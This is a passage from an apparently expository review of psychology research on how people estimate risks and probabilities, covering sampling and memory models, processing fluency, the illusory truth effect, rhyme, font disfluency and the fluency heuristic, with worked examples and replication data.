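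But with only two imagined trips, both will be crashes a quarter of the time. The driver then has no safe trips to weigh against the crashes, and the estimate is −1. Averaged over all possibilities, the estimate is about −0.25, or 250 times the true value. With ten imagined trips, the average is about −0.0023, still more than twice the true value. The correction therefore works well only if a person imagines many outcomes, so someone in a hurry, who imagines only a few, will overweight rare disasters.

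The rule requires the average *ū*, which is what the person is trying to estimate, so in practice they would have to start with a rough guess.

It is also the best rule only when the number of imagined outcomes is large. Nobandegani and colleagues derived a version for any number, *s*. If *d* is the distance |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|, their formula can be rearranged as:

*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × √(*d*² + *d*/√*s*)

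When the number of samples, *s*, is large, the second term under the root disappears and the original rule returns. When *s* is small, ordinary outcomes get a larger share. Relative to probability, the original rule inflates an extreme outcome (*d* = 10) 100 times as much as a mild one (*d* = 0.1). With two samples, the new rule inflates it only about 36 times as much. They call the model *metacognitive* because the person adjusts the sampling to the time available.

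Both versions imply that people over-represent extreme events, whether those events are common or rare. Nobandegani and colleagues report that Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu had already confirmed this experimentally. The new version also reproduces two well-known patterns in choices between gambles. First, people tend to prefer a small chance of a large prize to the gamble's average value in cash, but prefer the cash when the prize is likely. Second, they prefer a sure million dollars to a one-in-ten chance of ten million, but prefer to gamble when the sums are small. In both patterns, the preferences reverse for losses.

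Using two samples and a standard utility formula, the new version reproduced the first pattern, which the original rule matched only in part. It reproduced the second with a different utility formula, and the original rule failed under the same settings. Economists and psychologists had known about both patterns for decades, and the utility formulas came from earlier work. The simulations show that the theory can generate the patterns, which is weaker support than predicting something new. Nobandegani and colleagues also derived a new and surprising prediction, but left it for others to test.

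It is now less clear whether the theory applies to judgements about causes of death. Nobandegani and colleagues cite the 1978 study as an example of what the theory explains, but Pachur's reanalysis suggests that people do not generally overestimate dramatic deaths. The theory may fit the Swiss question about money better, since people answering it judge how bad a death is, and dread did influence their answers.

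### Similarity and interference

*Memory and Probability* (Bordalo and colleagues, 2023) offers a model in which the difficulty lies in recall itself. People tend to recall experiences that resemble what they are thinking about (*similarity*), and other experiences hinder that recall (*interference*). The model does not use extremity.

Suppose a person compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂. Let *S*(*e*, H) be the average similarity between a stored experience *e* and all the experiences that fit H. The probability of recalling *e* while thinking about H is its share of the total similarity:

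*r*(*e*, H) = *S*(*e*, H) / Σ *S*(*e*′, H)

The sum runs over every experience *e*′ in memory, relevant or not. Adding up *r*(*e*, H) for the experiences that do fit H gives *r*(H), the chance that an attempt to recall an example of H succeeds. The person makes many attempts for each hypothesis and compares the successes:

estimated probability of H₁ = *r*(H₁) / (*r*(H₁) + *r*(H₂))

For example, imagine that someone remembers 100 deaths, ten by drowning and 90 from heart attacks. Let the similarity of two deaths be 1 if they had the same cause and 0.2 if they did not:

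*r*(drowning) = 10 / (10 + 90 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

*r*(heart attack) = 90 / (90 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

estimate for drowning = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.98) ≈ 0.27

Drowning accounts for 10 per cent of the remembered deaths but is estimated at 27 per cent. Thinking about drowning brings drownings to mind, and the many heart attacks interfere only weakly because they are so different. The result resembles the primary bias, and it arises without media distortion, since the stored cases are in the correct proportions.

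The model also implies that estimates depend on how an event is described, as support theory had earlier proposed for probability judgements. If the ten rarer deaths were a mixture of less similar accidents, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the estimate would fall from 27 to about 18 per cent. An unlikely event gets this boost only if something prompts the person to think about it, because otherwise they may never search for it.

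Bordalo and colleagues show that the same mechanism can lead people to overestimate unlikely events that a question mentions and neglect those it does not. It also reproduces the availability and representativeness heuristics, as well as overreaction and underreaction to new information. Its distinctive prediction is that people can give different estimates for two equally probable hypotheses because of their content. Experiments by Bordalo and colleagues strongly supported such predictions.

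That is more direct evidence than the gambling simulations provide. But nobody can observe how similar two memories are, and if researchers choose the similarities after seeing people's estimates, they can make the model fit many patterns of error. The most informative tests are therefore ones where the experimenter decides what people store in memory and how similar the items are, and predicts their estimates in advance. This is harder to do for causes of death, because the relevant memories differ from person to person and go back many years.

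## When does ease of processing make things seem true, familiar or likeable?

Someone estimating how many people drown each year can search their memory for drownings, but a reader who has never heard of Osorno has no memories to help judge whether "Osorno is in Chile" is true. If pressed, the reader will still usually lean one way. Many psychologists think that such readers go by processing fluency, meaning how easily they take in the statement, and that fluency can also make a name seem familiar or a picture attractive.

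### Changing and measuring fluency

Experimenters lower perceptual fluency by using pale or awkward type, blurring pictures or showing things only briefly. They change conceptual fluency through context. "Oven" is easier to process after "the baker put the loaf in the" than after "the man stood next to the" because the first phrase makes the word more predictable. Rhyme may work in a similar way, since the first rhyming word helps people predict the sound of the second. Hard-to-pronounce words and unfamiliar accents also reduce fluency, according to *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018).

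Repeating a sentence raises both kinds of fluency, because the letters and the meaning are the same each time. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, repeated the content in new words to raise only the fluency that comes from meaning. People first read that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag, and later that Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to.

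Speed, accuracy and ratings of ease can give different results when used to measure fluency. When people judge whether a statement is true, their response time includes the time they take to recognise the letters, understand the meaning and decide. Ratings of ease can only capture ease that people notice.

### Repeated statements

In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people believe a statement more when they have seen it before. Students rated plausible but obscure statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and it rose for both true and false statements. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

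Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read some statements and later rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. Repeated statements were rated truer than new ones, with a difference of *g* = 0.37 (interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correction for publication bias. (Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a slight adjustment for small samples.) An earlier meta-analysis of studies up to 2006 estimated the same difference at about 0.5.

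The correction was PEESE, which tends to overestimate true effects that are close to zero. It is unlikely to have done so here, because the most precise studies cluster around the corrected estimate. In the few-versus-many literature, by contrast, the largest experiments found almost no effect.

The exact size of the effect is still uncertain. Many papers left out statistics needed for the calculation, so Ye and colleagues filled in a missing standard deviation for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and a missing correlation for 282. Using the most extreme plausible values gave average effects between 0.35 and 0.44. They also judged only 43 of the 182 studies to be at low risk of bias, mostly because so few were preregistered, though the low-risk studies did not give significantly different results.

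The average also covers a wide range. The estimated variance in true effects was 0.131 between studies and 0.071 within them, which makes a standard deviation of √0.202, or about 0.45. If true effects follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them lie between about −0.5 and 1.25. Part of this spread comes from experiments that set out to weaken the effect, and much of it depends on what people do when they first meet a statement:

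| First encounter with the statements | Later advantage of repeated statements (*g*) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| People simply read or hear them | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People do an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People judge whether they are true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| A cue indicates that they are true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| A cue indicates that they are false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

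Judging whether statements are true when they are first presented removes most of the effect of repetition, but some experiments suggest that this protection wears off after about two days. That would explain why Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino still found an effect. Their students judged the truth of every statement in every session, but the sessions were two weeks apart, so they had time to forget their earlier judgements.

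Some cues that a statement is false reduce the effect more than others. Compared with no cue, telling people after the first phase which statements were false (delayed feedback) lowered the effect by about 1.1, and attributing false statements to an unreliable source lowered it by about 0.7. Labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, made no reliable difference. The estimate for labels comes from only five effect sizes and the one for delayed feedback from seven, so the ranking could easily change.

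Repetition had a smaller effect on news headlines (0.17) than on trivia and similar statements (0.41). Headlines are less often ambiguous, and people may be more suspicious of anything that looks like a social media post. Most of the evidence comes from trivia and similar statements, and those figures probably overstate how much seeing a false headline once more makes it seem true.

Warnings may also lead the experiments to underestimate the effect. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) point out that researchers usually warn participants that some of the statements they are about to see are false, whereas rumours and advertisements come without such a warning. In their own experiments, a warning before the first reading weakened the effect. The pooled data support this only weakly. The effect was 0.44 without a warning and 0.34 with one, and this difference was not significant once Ye and colleagues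 had controlled for other features of the studies. They suggest that a warning adds little when people are already judging truth.

### Colour, rhyme and phrasing

If repetition works by making a statement easier to process, other ways of making it easier should also raise belief. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested this with print colour. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easier to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students called the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often.

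That result became a standard illustration of fluency, but the difference was tiny (*d* of about 0.13). By the usual formula, a comparison of two separate groups would need more than 900 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) looked for the colour effect again in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They were following up a 2008 experiment which suggested that colour matters most when it changes unexpectedly, as when a clear statement follows several faint ones. Neither the level of contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected judgements of truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had changed fluency. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect of colour looked less robust than researchers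 had thought.

Vogel and colleagues found that strong contrast between text and background made statements seem truer, by 0.10 of a point on a six-point scale in one experiment and 0.24 in another. But their faint statements were very faint, with a contrast below 1.5 to 1, where 1 to 1 is invisible. Colour may therefore slightly influence belief when a statement is barely legible, but there is little reason to expect ordinary differences in print to have any effect.

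People seem to judge sayings as more accurate when they rhyme. For *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "Woes unite foes", and replaced one rhyming word in each with a synonym to get versions like "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each rated ten sayings that rhymed and twenty that didn't. On a nine-point scale of how accurately the sayings described human behaviour, the rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two kinds of altered version averaged 5.15 and 5.33. When asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate in general, all 60 students said no.

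In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same two psychologists reported that the advantage of rhyming sayings shrank when they cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. They suggested that rhyme makes a saying easier to process and that people mistake this ease for conviction. The first experiment does not support that explanation very well. Students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and the rhyming versions scored 7.06, against 6.83 and 7.11 for the others. Rhyme may have created a kind of ease that the ratings of understanding didn't measure, or the students may simply have enjoyed it.

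The synonyms may also have lowered the ratings by making some sayings clumsy. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which is clumsy even apart from the lost rhyme. A pilot group confirmed that the versions meant the same, but not that they sounded equally natural. Clumsiness alone is unlikely to explain a gap of a full point, since many of the replacements read well. But 60 students is a small sample, and rhyme has been tested far less than repetition.

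Other features of style have smaller effects. Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and colleagues (2020) studied sayings that repeat words in reverse order, such as "eat to live, don't live to eat". People rated them as more accurate than reworded versions in all four studies, significantly so in three, but the largest difference was 0.20 of a point, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. In the one study that measured speed, people also judged the reversed sayings faster, which explained part of the difference. Henderson retested an earlier finding that people believe trivia more readily in concrete wording than in abstract wording. The study was a Registered Report, which a journal agrees to publish before the researchers know the results. Its two experiments found effects of 0.08 and 0.11 of a standard deviation, both smaller than in the original study, and the intervals for both included zero.

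### Is the repetition effect really about ease?

These weak results raise the question of whether repetition works through fluency. According to a rival account, *referential theory*, people judge whether a statement is true by whether it fits with what they have in memory. Reading that the second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag links "Gulliver", "second" and "Brobdingnag" in memory, so a reader who sees the statement again finds connected ideas that match it.

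The two accounts make different predictions about a statement that shares its words with an earlier one but contradicts it. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologists Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom, in which people read statements like "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" and later judged ones like "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi". Reading the first statement made people respond faster to the second but believe it less. If people simply took ease as a sign of truth, they would have believed it more.

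Vogel and colleagues reply that response time is the wrong measure because it combines the ease of seeing words with the ease of fitting their meaning into existing knowledge. "Falstaff" and "Verdi" might be quicker to recognise while the claim is harder to accept. This reply saves the fluency account but brings it very close to referential theory, which describes much the same ease of fitting meaning into memory. The pooled finding that paraphrases work at least as well as exact repetition (0.63 against 0.36, not a significant difference) fits both accounts and counts against the idea that the effect depends on familiar-looking print.

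### Names that become famous

People who find a stimulus easy to process may conclude that they have met it before, even if it is easy only because it was displayed clearly or for a long time. In 1989 the memory researcher Larry Jacoby and colleagues used this effect to make obscure people seem famous. Participants read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, after being told that none of the names were famous. They then judged the fame of these names, new obscure names and moderately famous names.

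Participants who took the test straight away were less likely to call a name from the list famous than a new obscure one, because they could remember where they had seen the listed names. Those tested a day later were more likely to call the listed names famous, because the names still seemed familiar but they had forgotten why. In related experiments, Jacoby and colleagues distracted people while they read the list, which left them less able to recognise the names but more likely to call them famous.

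This design is strong because conscious memory works against the error. Anyone who remembered a name from the list knew that its owner was not famous, so people cannot have made the mistake by deliberately recalling the list. However, a name could feel familiar because some trace of it remains in memory, without the person noticing that it is easier to read. The experiment can't separate this explanation from one based on ease of reading.

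Repetition can also make people think they already knew a fact. The Debrief's *Truth Effect* reports four experiments by Felix Speckmann and Christian Unkelbach with 773 people. In the first, nearly 200 people saw 25 of 50 trivia statements, such as that a koala's pouch opens towards the rear, and then said for all 50 whether they had already known them. They were more likely to say they had known the repeated ones. Someone who mistakes a memory of the list for their own prior knowledge has lost the most useful defence against repetition.

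### Liking and beauty

Robert Zajonc, a social psychologist, argued in 1968 that people come to like things simply by being exposed to them repeatedly. Researchers have observed this *mere-exposure effect* with words, pictures and faces, and Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of about 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. That figure predates the corrections for publication bias that have reduced many other estimates, so the true average is probably lower.

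Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that people enjoy looking at an object more when they can process it more easily, and that repetition is only one of several things that make processing easier. This would explain why people tend to prefer symmetrical shapes, typical examples of a category and figures that stand out from the background. In 1998, the same three psychologists had shown people circles of varying contrast, asking some how pretty the circles were and others how ugly. People found high-contrast circles both prettier and less ugly. If ease had merely strengthened whatever answer the question suggested, the high-contrast circles should have seemed uglier to the second group.

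Ease of processing makes a statement seem true only when people believe that ease is linked to accuracy. People may like what is easy to process without drawing any such inference, because ease is pleasant in itself. Schwarz cites experiments in which people who processed easy stimuli reported better moods and tensed the muscles used in smiling.

Vogel and colleagues compared truth and beauty in the same experiments. Participants read 28 trivia statements, then judged a mixture of paraphrases of these and new statements, with half of each kind in strong contrast and half in weak. In the first experiment, 264 people rated 56 statements either for truth or for how pretty they looked. In the second, 102 people judged 48 statements. They saw each one for five seconds and learned only afterwards which judgement to make, so they could not ignore the meaning of a statement when rating its looks.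 These are the differences in average rating on a six-point scale:

| Judgement | Gain from repeated content | Gain from strong contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth, second experiment | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Beauty, first experiment | None | 1.00 |
| Beauty, second experiment | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Contrast affected judgements of truth only slightly, but the same colours moved ratings of beauty by a full point or more, so the small effect on truth probably wasn't due to a weak manipulation. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell different kinds of ease apart and use the kind that seems relevant. However, the beauty results could have a simpler explanation. Pale letters on a pale background may look ugly, as clashing colours do, regardless of how easy the words are to read.

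### What limits these effects

Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to accept statements they knew were false, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, likewise conclude that repetition raises belief in claims that are implausible or contradict prior knowledge. The effect seems to have a limit, since Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements.

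Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which people consult ease first and their knowledge only if ease gives no answer. The alternative is that people look for knowledge first. Let *K* be the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, *F* the chance that ease leads them to say "true", and *G* the chance that they say "true" when guessing. The probability of accepting a false statement is then:

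knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose that people know the answer 80 per cent of the time (*K* = 0.8), that half their guesses are "true" (*G* = 0.5), and that repetition raises their chance of relying on ease (*F*) from 0.1 to 0.3. Repetition then raises acceptance of a false statement from 11 to 13 per cent if people use knowledge before ease, and from 19 to 37 per cent if they use ease first. For statements about which people know nothing (*K* = 0), both versions predict the same rise, from 55 to 65 per cent.

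*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared such models again. Both fitted existing data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish them, strongly favoured the version in which knowledge comes first. If that result holds up, repetition mostly misleads people who don't know the answer or fail to think of it. The disagreement with the earlier study is unresolved, and 324 people is a modest sample for settling it.

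Noticing where the ease comes from can also weaken its influence. Vogel and colleagues cite research in which people who realised they had seen a picture several times discounted this when rating how much they liked it, since having seen something often is no reason to find it attractive. The caution about rhyme and the immediate test of fame worked similarly. Knowing about repetition helps less with judgements of truth. In the pooled data, warnings just before the final judgement made no difference, and the effect has persisted even when people were paid for accurate answers. Perhaps people who notice that they have heard a claim before see this as a fair reason to believe it, which in daily life it often is. *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, 2024) found that people think repetition sways them less than it does, and less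 than it sways others, so they also have little motive to correct for it.

People learn little from ease they expect. Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams showed this in 1998 using ordinary words, nonwords that are hard to pronounce, and nonwords such as "hension" that are surprisingly easy to say. Participants read the ordinary words fastest, but they most often mistook nonwords like "hension" for items from an earlier list. They knew why a real word was easy to read but had no ready explanation for the ease of "hension". If, as Wänke and Hansen argue, people judge ease relative to a standard, fluency should matter most when easy and difficult items are mixed. Almost all repetition studies mix repeated and new statements. Only five of the 366 effect sizes came from designs in which each person rated only one kind. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is unclear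 how much repetition affects someone who has no new statements for comparison.

People can also learn to treat ease as a sign that a statement is false. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements that were false when shown in high contrast and true when shown in low contrast. He then tested them with repeated and new statements, and they judged the repeated ones *less* likely to be true. This is good evidence that how people interpret ease depends on what they have learned. It also suggests that people usually associate ease with truth because they encounter true statements repeated more often than false ones.

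Rita Silva and colleagues later found a limit to such lessons. They repeated the training but varied both repetition and contrast in the test. With both kinds of ease present, participants distrusted high contrast, as they had learned to, but still trusted repetition. A reader who learns to distrust slick design may therefore be no better protected against a familiar slogan.

### Does hard-to-read type make people think?

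If ease encourages people to accept a first impression, difficulty might make them check it. Adam Alter and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Forty students attempted the problems, either in clear type or in small, pale type that was hard to read. Of those given the clear type, 90 per cent got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35 per cent of those given the pale type.

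The finding was attractive because the remedy cost nothing, but it rested on only about 20 people per group. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer, Shane Frederick (who had devised the test) and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many problems people solved. The pooled data covered more than 7,000 people, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Two equal groups from a sample that size would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.07.

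Meyer and colleagues also tested whether poor type helped only some people or only in some settings. They found that its effect did not depend on cognitive ability, how the problems were presented or where people took the test. Poor type slowed people down slightly but, as in the colour studies, making reading harder did not produce the predicted change in judgement. Someone who takes longer to read the bat-and-ball problem can still accept ten cents without checking.

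Connor Diemand-Yauman and colleagues made a similar claim about learning in 2011, reporting that students, including pupils at a high school in Ohio, remembered more from material in hard-to-read type. In *Fortune is fickle*, Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015) pointed out that the type was also unusual, so it may have drawn attention by standing out, and their own experiments found no benefit for learning. A later typeface, Sans Forgetica, was designed to make text memorable by making it harder to read. *Disfluent difficulties are not desirable difficulties* compared it with Arial in four experiments. People rated Sans Forgetica as harder to read but remembered no more of the text, and sometimes less.

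## How do processing fluency and accessibility differ?

Accessibility is a state of information in memory, whereas ease of retrieval and processing fluency are experiences. A colleague's name can be highly accessible to someone who is asleep, but that person feels no ease until they wake up and use the name. They experience ease of retrieval when they search their memory for the name, and processing fluency when they read it on a door.

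The experience of ease can be a poor guide to the state of memory. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) ran three experiments in which the more easily people recalled something on one task, the less likely they were to recall it on a later one. Participants predicted the opposite, because they judged their future recall by how easily they had recalled it on the first task.

Asking for more examples makes retrieval harder, whereas faint type or an awkward name makes processing harder. Bodily effort affects both. Schwarz (2021) notes that furrowing the brow makes anything seem harder, including recalling one's own behaviour and recognising names. In one experiment, participants who furrowed their brows rated both famous and obscure people as less famous.

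How easily people recall information can shift their judgement in the opposite direction from the content they recall. Sheaffer, Goldsmith and Pansky (2018), in *Why Were Those Details So Hard for Me to Recall?*, gave 60 students a murder report with ten details that incriminated the suspect and ten that exonerated him. Students who then had to recall nine incriminating details thought him less likely to be guilty than students who had to recall three (3.9 against 5.0 on a ten-point scale). The result is fragile, because the difference (*d* = 0.57) was barely statistically significant with 30 people per group. The researchers had also given the nine-detail group an easy memory task beforehand, and the three-detail group a hard one, to strengthen the contrast.

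Knowledge is the main alternative to processing fluency as a basis for judgement. A reader who remembers that Osorno is in Chile doesn't need to judge the statement by how smoothly it reads. People usually have no recalled list to use instead of fluency.

People also draw different conclusions from easy recall and easy perception. Wänke and Hansen observe that easy recall makes a judgement follow the recalled content more closely, while easy perception makes things more likeable and statements more believable. Easy recall can therefore push a judgement in either direction. Someone who easily recalls a chemical's accidents should think it more dangerous, and someone who easily recalls years of safe use should think it less dangerous. Easy perception makes a picture more attractive whatever it shows. It also makes a statement seem truer, but whether that raises or lowers a person's opinion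 of a chemical depends on what the statement says.

### A leaflet about a chemical

Suppose researchers ask people who live near a factory to list either two or eight chemical accidents. Everyone then reads a leaflet warning that a solvent at the factory can damage the lungs. Half of each group get clear print and half get faint print. Finally, they rate how dangerous the solvent is.

If people judge by accessible content, those who listed eight accidents should give higher ratings, because they have more examples of danger in mind. If they judge by ease of retrieval, those who listed two should give higher ratings, because accidents that come to mind easily seem common. Neither influence depends on the print, as long as everyone can read it.

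Processing fluency could raise or lower ratings of a solvent's hazard. Clear print might make a warning about the solvent seem truer, which would raise the ratings, but it might also make the solvent seem familiar, which would lower them. Schwarz (2010), in *Meaning in Context*, describes an experiment in which people rated supposed food additives as more hazardous when their names were hard to pronounce, such as Fluthractnip, than when they were easier, such as Magnalroxate. The hard names seemed more novel, which statistically accounted for the difference. It is a guess that clear print would have the same effect as easy pronunciation.

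| Group | Accessible content | Ease of retrieval | Fluency: the warning seems true | Fluency: the solvent seems familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accidents, clear print | Less dangerous | More dangerous | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
| Two accidents, faint print | Less dangerous | More dangerous | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
| Eight accidents, clear print | More dangerous | Less dangerous | More dangerous | Less dangerous |
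| Eight accidents, faint print | More dangerous | Less dangerous | Less dangerous | More dangerous |

In all four groups, content conflicts with ease of retrieval, and the two effects of fluency conflict with each other. The effects of fluency would not conflict if the leaflet said that the solvent was safe. Clear print would then make the reassurance more believable and the solvent more familiar, and both changes would lower the ratings.

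None of these differences is likely to be large. Bartoš and Schimmack's estimate for the few-versus-many effect, *r* = 0.17, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. This is a net figure that already includes the opposing effect of the longer list's content. If it applied here, people who listed two accidents would rate the solvent about a third of a standard deviation more dangerous than people who listed eight. The effect of print colour on belief was smaller, with a *d* of about 0.13 even in the original study. Residents who worry about the factory might also base their ratings on the accidents they listed, as the men with a family history of heart disease based theirs on the habits they listed.

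The case also shows why an experimenter needs all four groups. If both estimates held and clear print affected only belief in the warning, people with two accidents and clear print would give ratings about 0.48 standard deviations higher than people with eight accidents and faint print. Anyone who compared only those two groups could not tell whether the list or the print had produced the difference.

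### One kind of ease or several?

In his 2004 review, Schwarz treated ease of retrieval and processing fluency as separate experiences. In 2009, the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued instead that ease of retrieval is one form of a single cue, fluency, which affects judgement in much the same way wherever the ease comes from.

Several papers treat ease of recall as a kind of processing fluency. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) put perceptual, conceptual and retrieval fluency under one name. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) describe Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability as the classic example of how fluency influences judgements of frequency. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, include recall too, and extend the idea to physical movement. Schwarz's vocabulary also shifted. His 2010 chapter still discusses accessibility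 and processing fluency in separate sections, but it calls accessibility the fluency of recall and thought generation.

The best argument for a single cue is that difficulty feels much the same whatever causes it, so people can easily mistake one source for another. The two kinds of difficulty can also lead to the same behaviour. Novemsky and colleagues found that people put off choosing a product when asked about ten reasons instead of two. In a similar experiment on print, they described two digital cameras in type that was easy or hard to read. Schwarz reports that 56 per cent of people put off the choice with the easy type and 71 per cent with the hard type, but the figure was 57 per cent when the experimenters drew attention to the type. The two difficulties can have the same result for different reasons, however. Struggling to think of ten reasons suggests that a camera has few advantages,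 whereas poor type may make the camera look unattractive or its description less credible.

Wänke and Undorf (2024), in *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, challenge the idea that the source of fluency makes no difference. In their research, conceptual fluency affected judgements of truth more than perceptual fluency did, and perceptual fluency affected judgements of beauty more. These results agree with those of Vogel and colleagues. They are evidence against a single all-purpose cue, but they don't directly show that recall is different, because both kinds of fluency concern a stimulus in front of the person.

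Replication results are another reason to keep the terms apart. Repetition reliably raises belief, while the effect of recalling few versus many examples is small at best and absent when people rate their own character. Grouping these findings together can make the weak ones look better supported than they are. Researchers can call both experiences fluency as long as they don't treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

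Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Cognitive Accessibility* (2016) merges the two terms by presenting the assertiveness experiment as a demonstration of processing fluency. According to the textbook, accessible things are quick to process, and people react positively to what they process quickly and judge by that reaction. This explanation doesn't fit half of the experiment. Students who easily recalled six *un*assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than students who struggled to recall twelve. If ease had only caused a positive reaction, they should have judged themselves more favourably.

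### Judging by the speed of recognition

Schooler and Hertwig gave the term *fluency heuristic* a narrower meaning in 2005. Their rule applies when someone compares two things and recognises the names of both. If the person recognises one name faster, they infer that the thing it names has more of whatever they are judging, such as population or wealth. Someone asked whether Chicago or Fresno is larger may recognise "Chicago" sooner and choose it.

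In *Fluency Heuristic*, Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008) distinguish the fluency heuristic from the availability heuristic. A person using availability to judge the risk of a heart attack considers how easily cases come to mind. A person using the fluency heuristic considers only how quickly they recognise the words "heart attack". The fluency heuristic falls between ease of retrieval and processing fluency, because the person sees the name but how quickly they recognise it depends partly on memory. Hertwig and colleagues do not mind if others count it as a version of availability, and consider it a precise one.

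Schooler and Hertwig built the rule into ACT-R, a computer model of human thought. In ACT-R, a memory becomes more active the more often and more recently a person has encountered its subject, and active memories are faster to retrieve. Retrieval speed therefore reflects how often a thing occurs in the person's surroundings, which may reflect its size or importance. Recent exposure can make speed misleading, as when a small town has just been in the news.

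To find out how well the rule could work, Hertwig and colleagues timed 160 students in Basel as they decided whether they had heard of various American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. They then took every pair in which a student recognised both names and the times differed by at least a tenth of a second, and calculated:

validity = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

*R* is the number of pairs in which the name recognised faster had the higher value, such as the larger population, and *W* is the number in which it had the lower value. Guessing would give a validity of 0.5. The validity was 0.66 for cities and 0.58 for companies and for music artists, so speed carries some information but not much. Recognising only one of the two names was a better guide in all five categories.

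People can also detect these differences in speed. Another 120 students saw pairs of names and said which one they had recognised faster. They were correct about three-quarters of the time when the gap was more than a tenth of a second, and little better than chance when it was smaller.

In a third study, 80 students in Berlin chose the larger city, the company with more revenue or the artist with higher sales. When the rule applied, their choices agreed with it 74 per cent of the time for cities, 63 per cent for companies and 68 per cent for artists. They may not have used the rule, however, because a student who knows that Chicago is enormous will choose it for that reason and will probably also recognise it quickly. A fourth study is more informative because the researchers manipulated fluency themselves, and choices still followed it.

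### Mistaking one kind of ease for another

Accessible information can feel easy to perceive or easy to recall, depending on the task. Schwarz describes an experiment in which Masson and Caldwell (1998) asked people to complete sentences such as "An archer shoots a bow and ____". This made the word "arrow" highly accessible. When the word then appeared on a screen, it seemed to stay there longer, or look clearer, than it otherwise would have. If the experimenters had asked people to list weapons instead, "arrow" would presumably have been easy to recall for the same reason.

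People can also make the opposite mistake and think they remember a word because it is easy to read. Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard (1990) showed people a rapid list of words, then tested their recognition with words that were printed more or less clearly. People were more likely to say that a clear word had been on the list. The effect disappeared when they knew that the clarity varied, because they then had another explanation for why some words were easier to read.

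People can mistake an effect of memory for a change in their surroundings. Jacoby and colleagues played sentences against background noise, and participants rated the noise as louder when the sentence was new to them than when they had studied it. They could make out the studied sentences more easily and apparently concluded that the noise was quieter.

These mistakes complicate the leaflet experiment. Residents who have just thought about spills and fumes may read a warning about fumes more quickly, and those who listed eight accidents may have more of the relevant words in mind than those who listed two. The length of the list could then change processing fluency as well as ease of retrieval. An experimenter could check this by timing each group as it reads the same print.

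Residents with clear print may also believe that they already knew about the solvent. Werth and Strack (2003) gave people questions with the answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and asked what they would have said without help. People who saw the material in easy-to-read colours gave answers closer to those they had just read. They seemed to take the ease as a sign that they had known the answer all along.

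### What people take ease to mean

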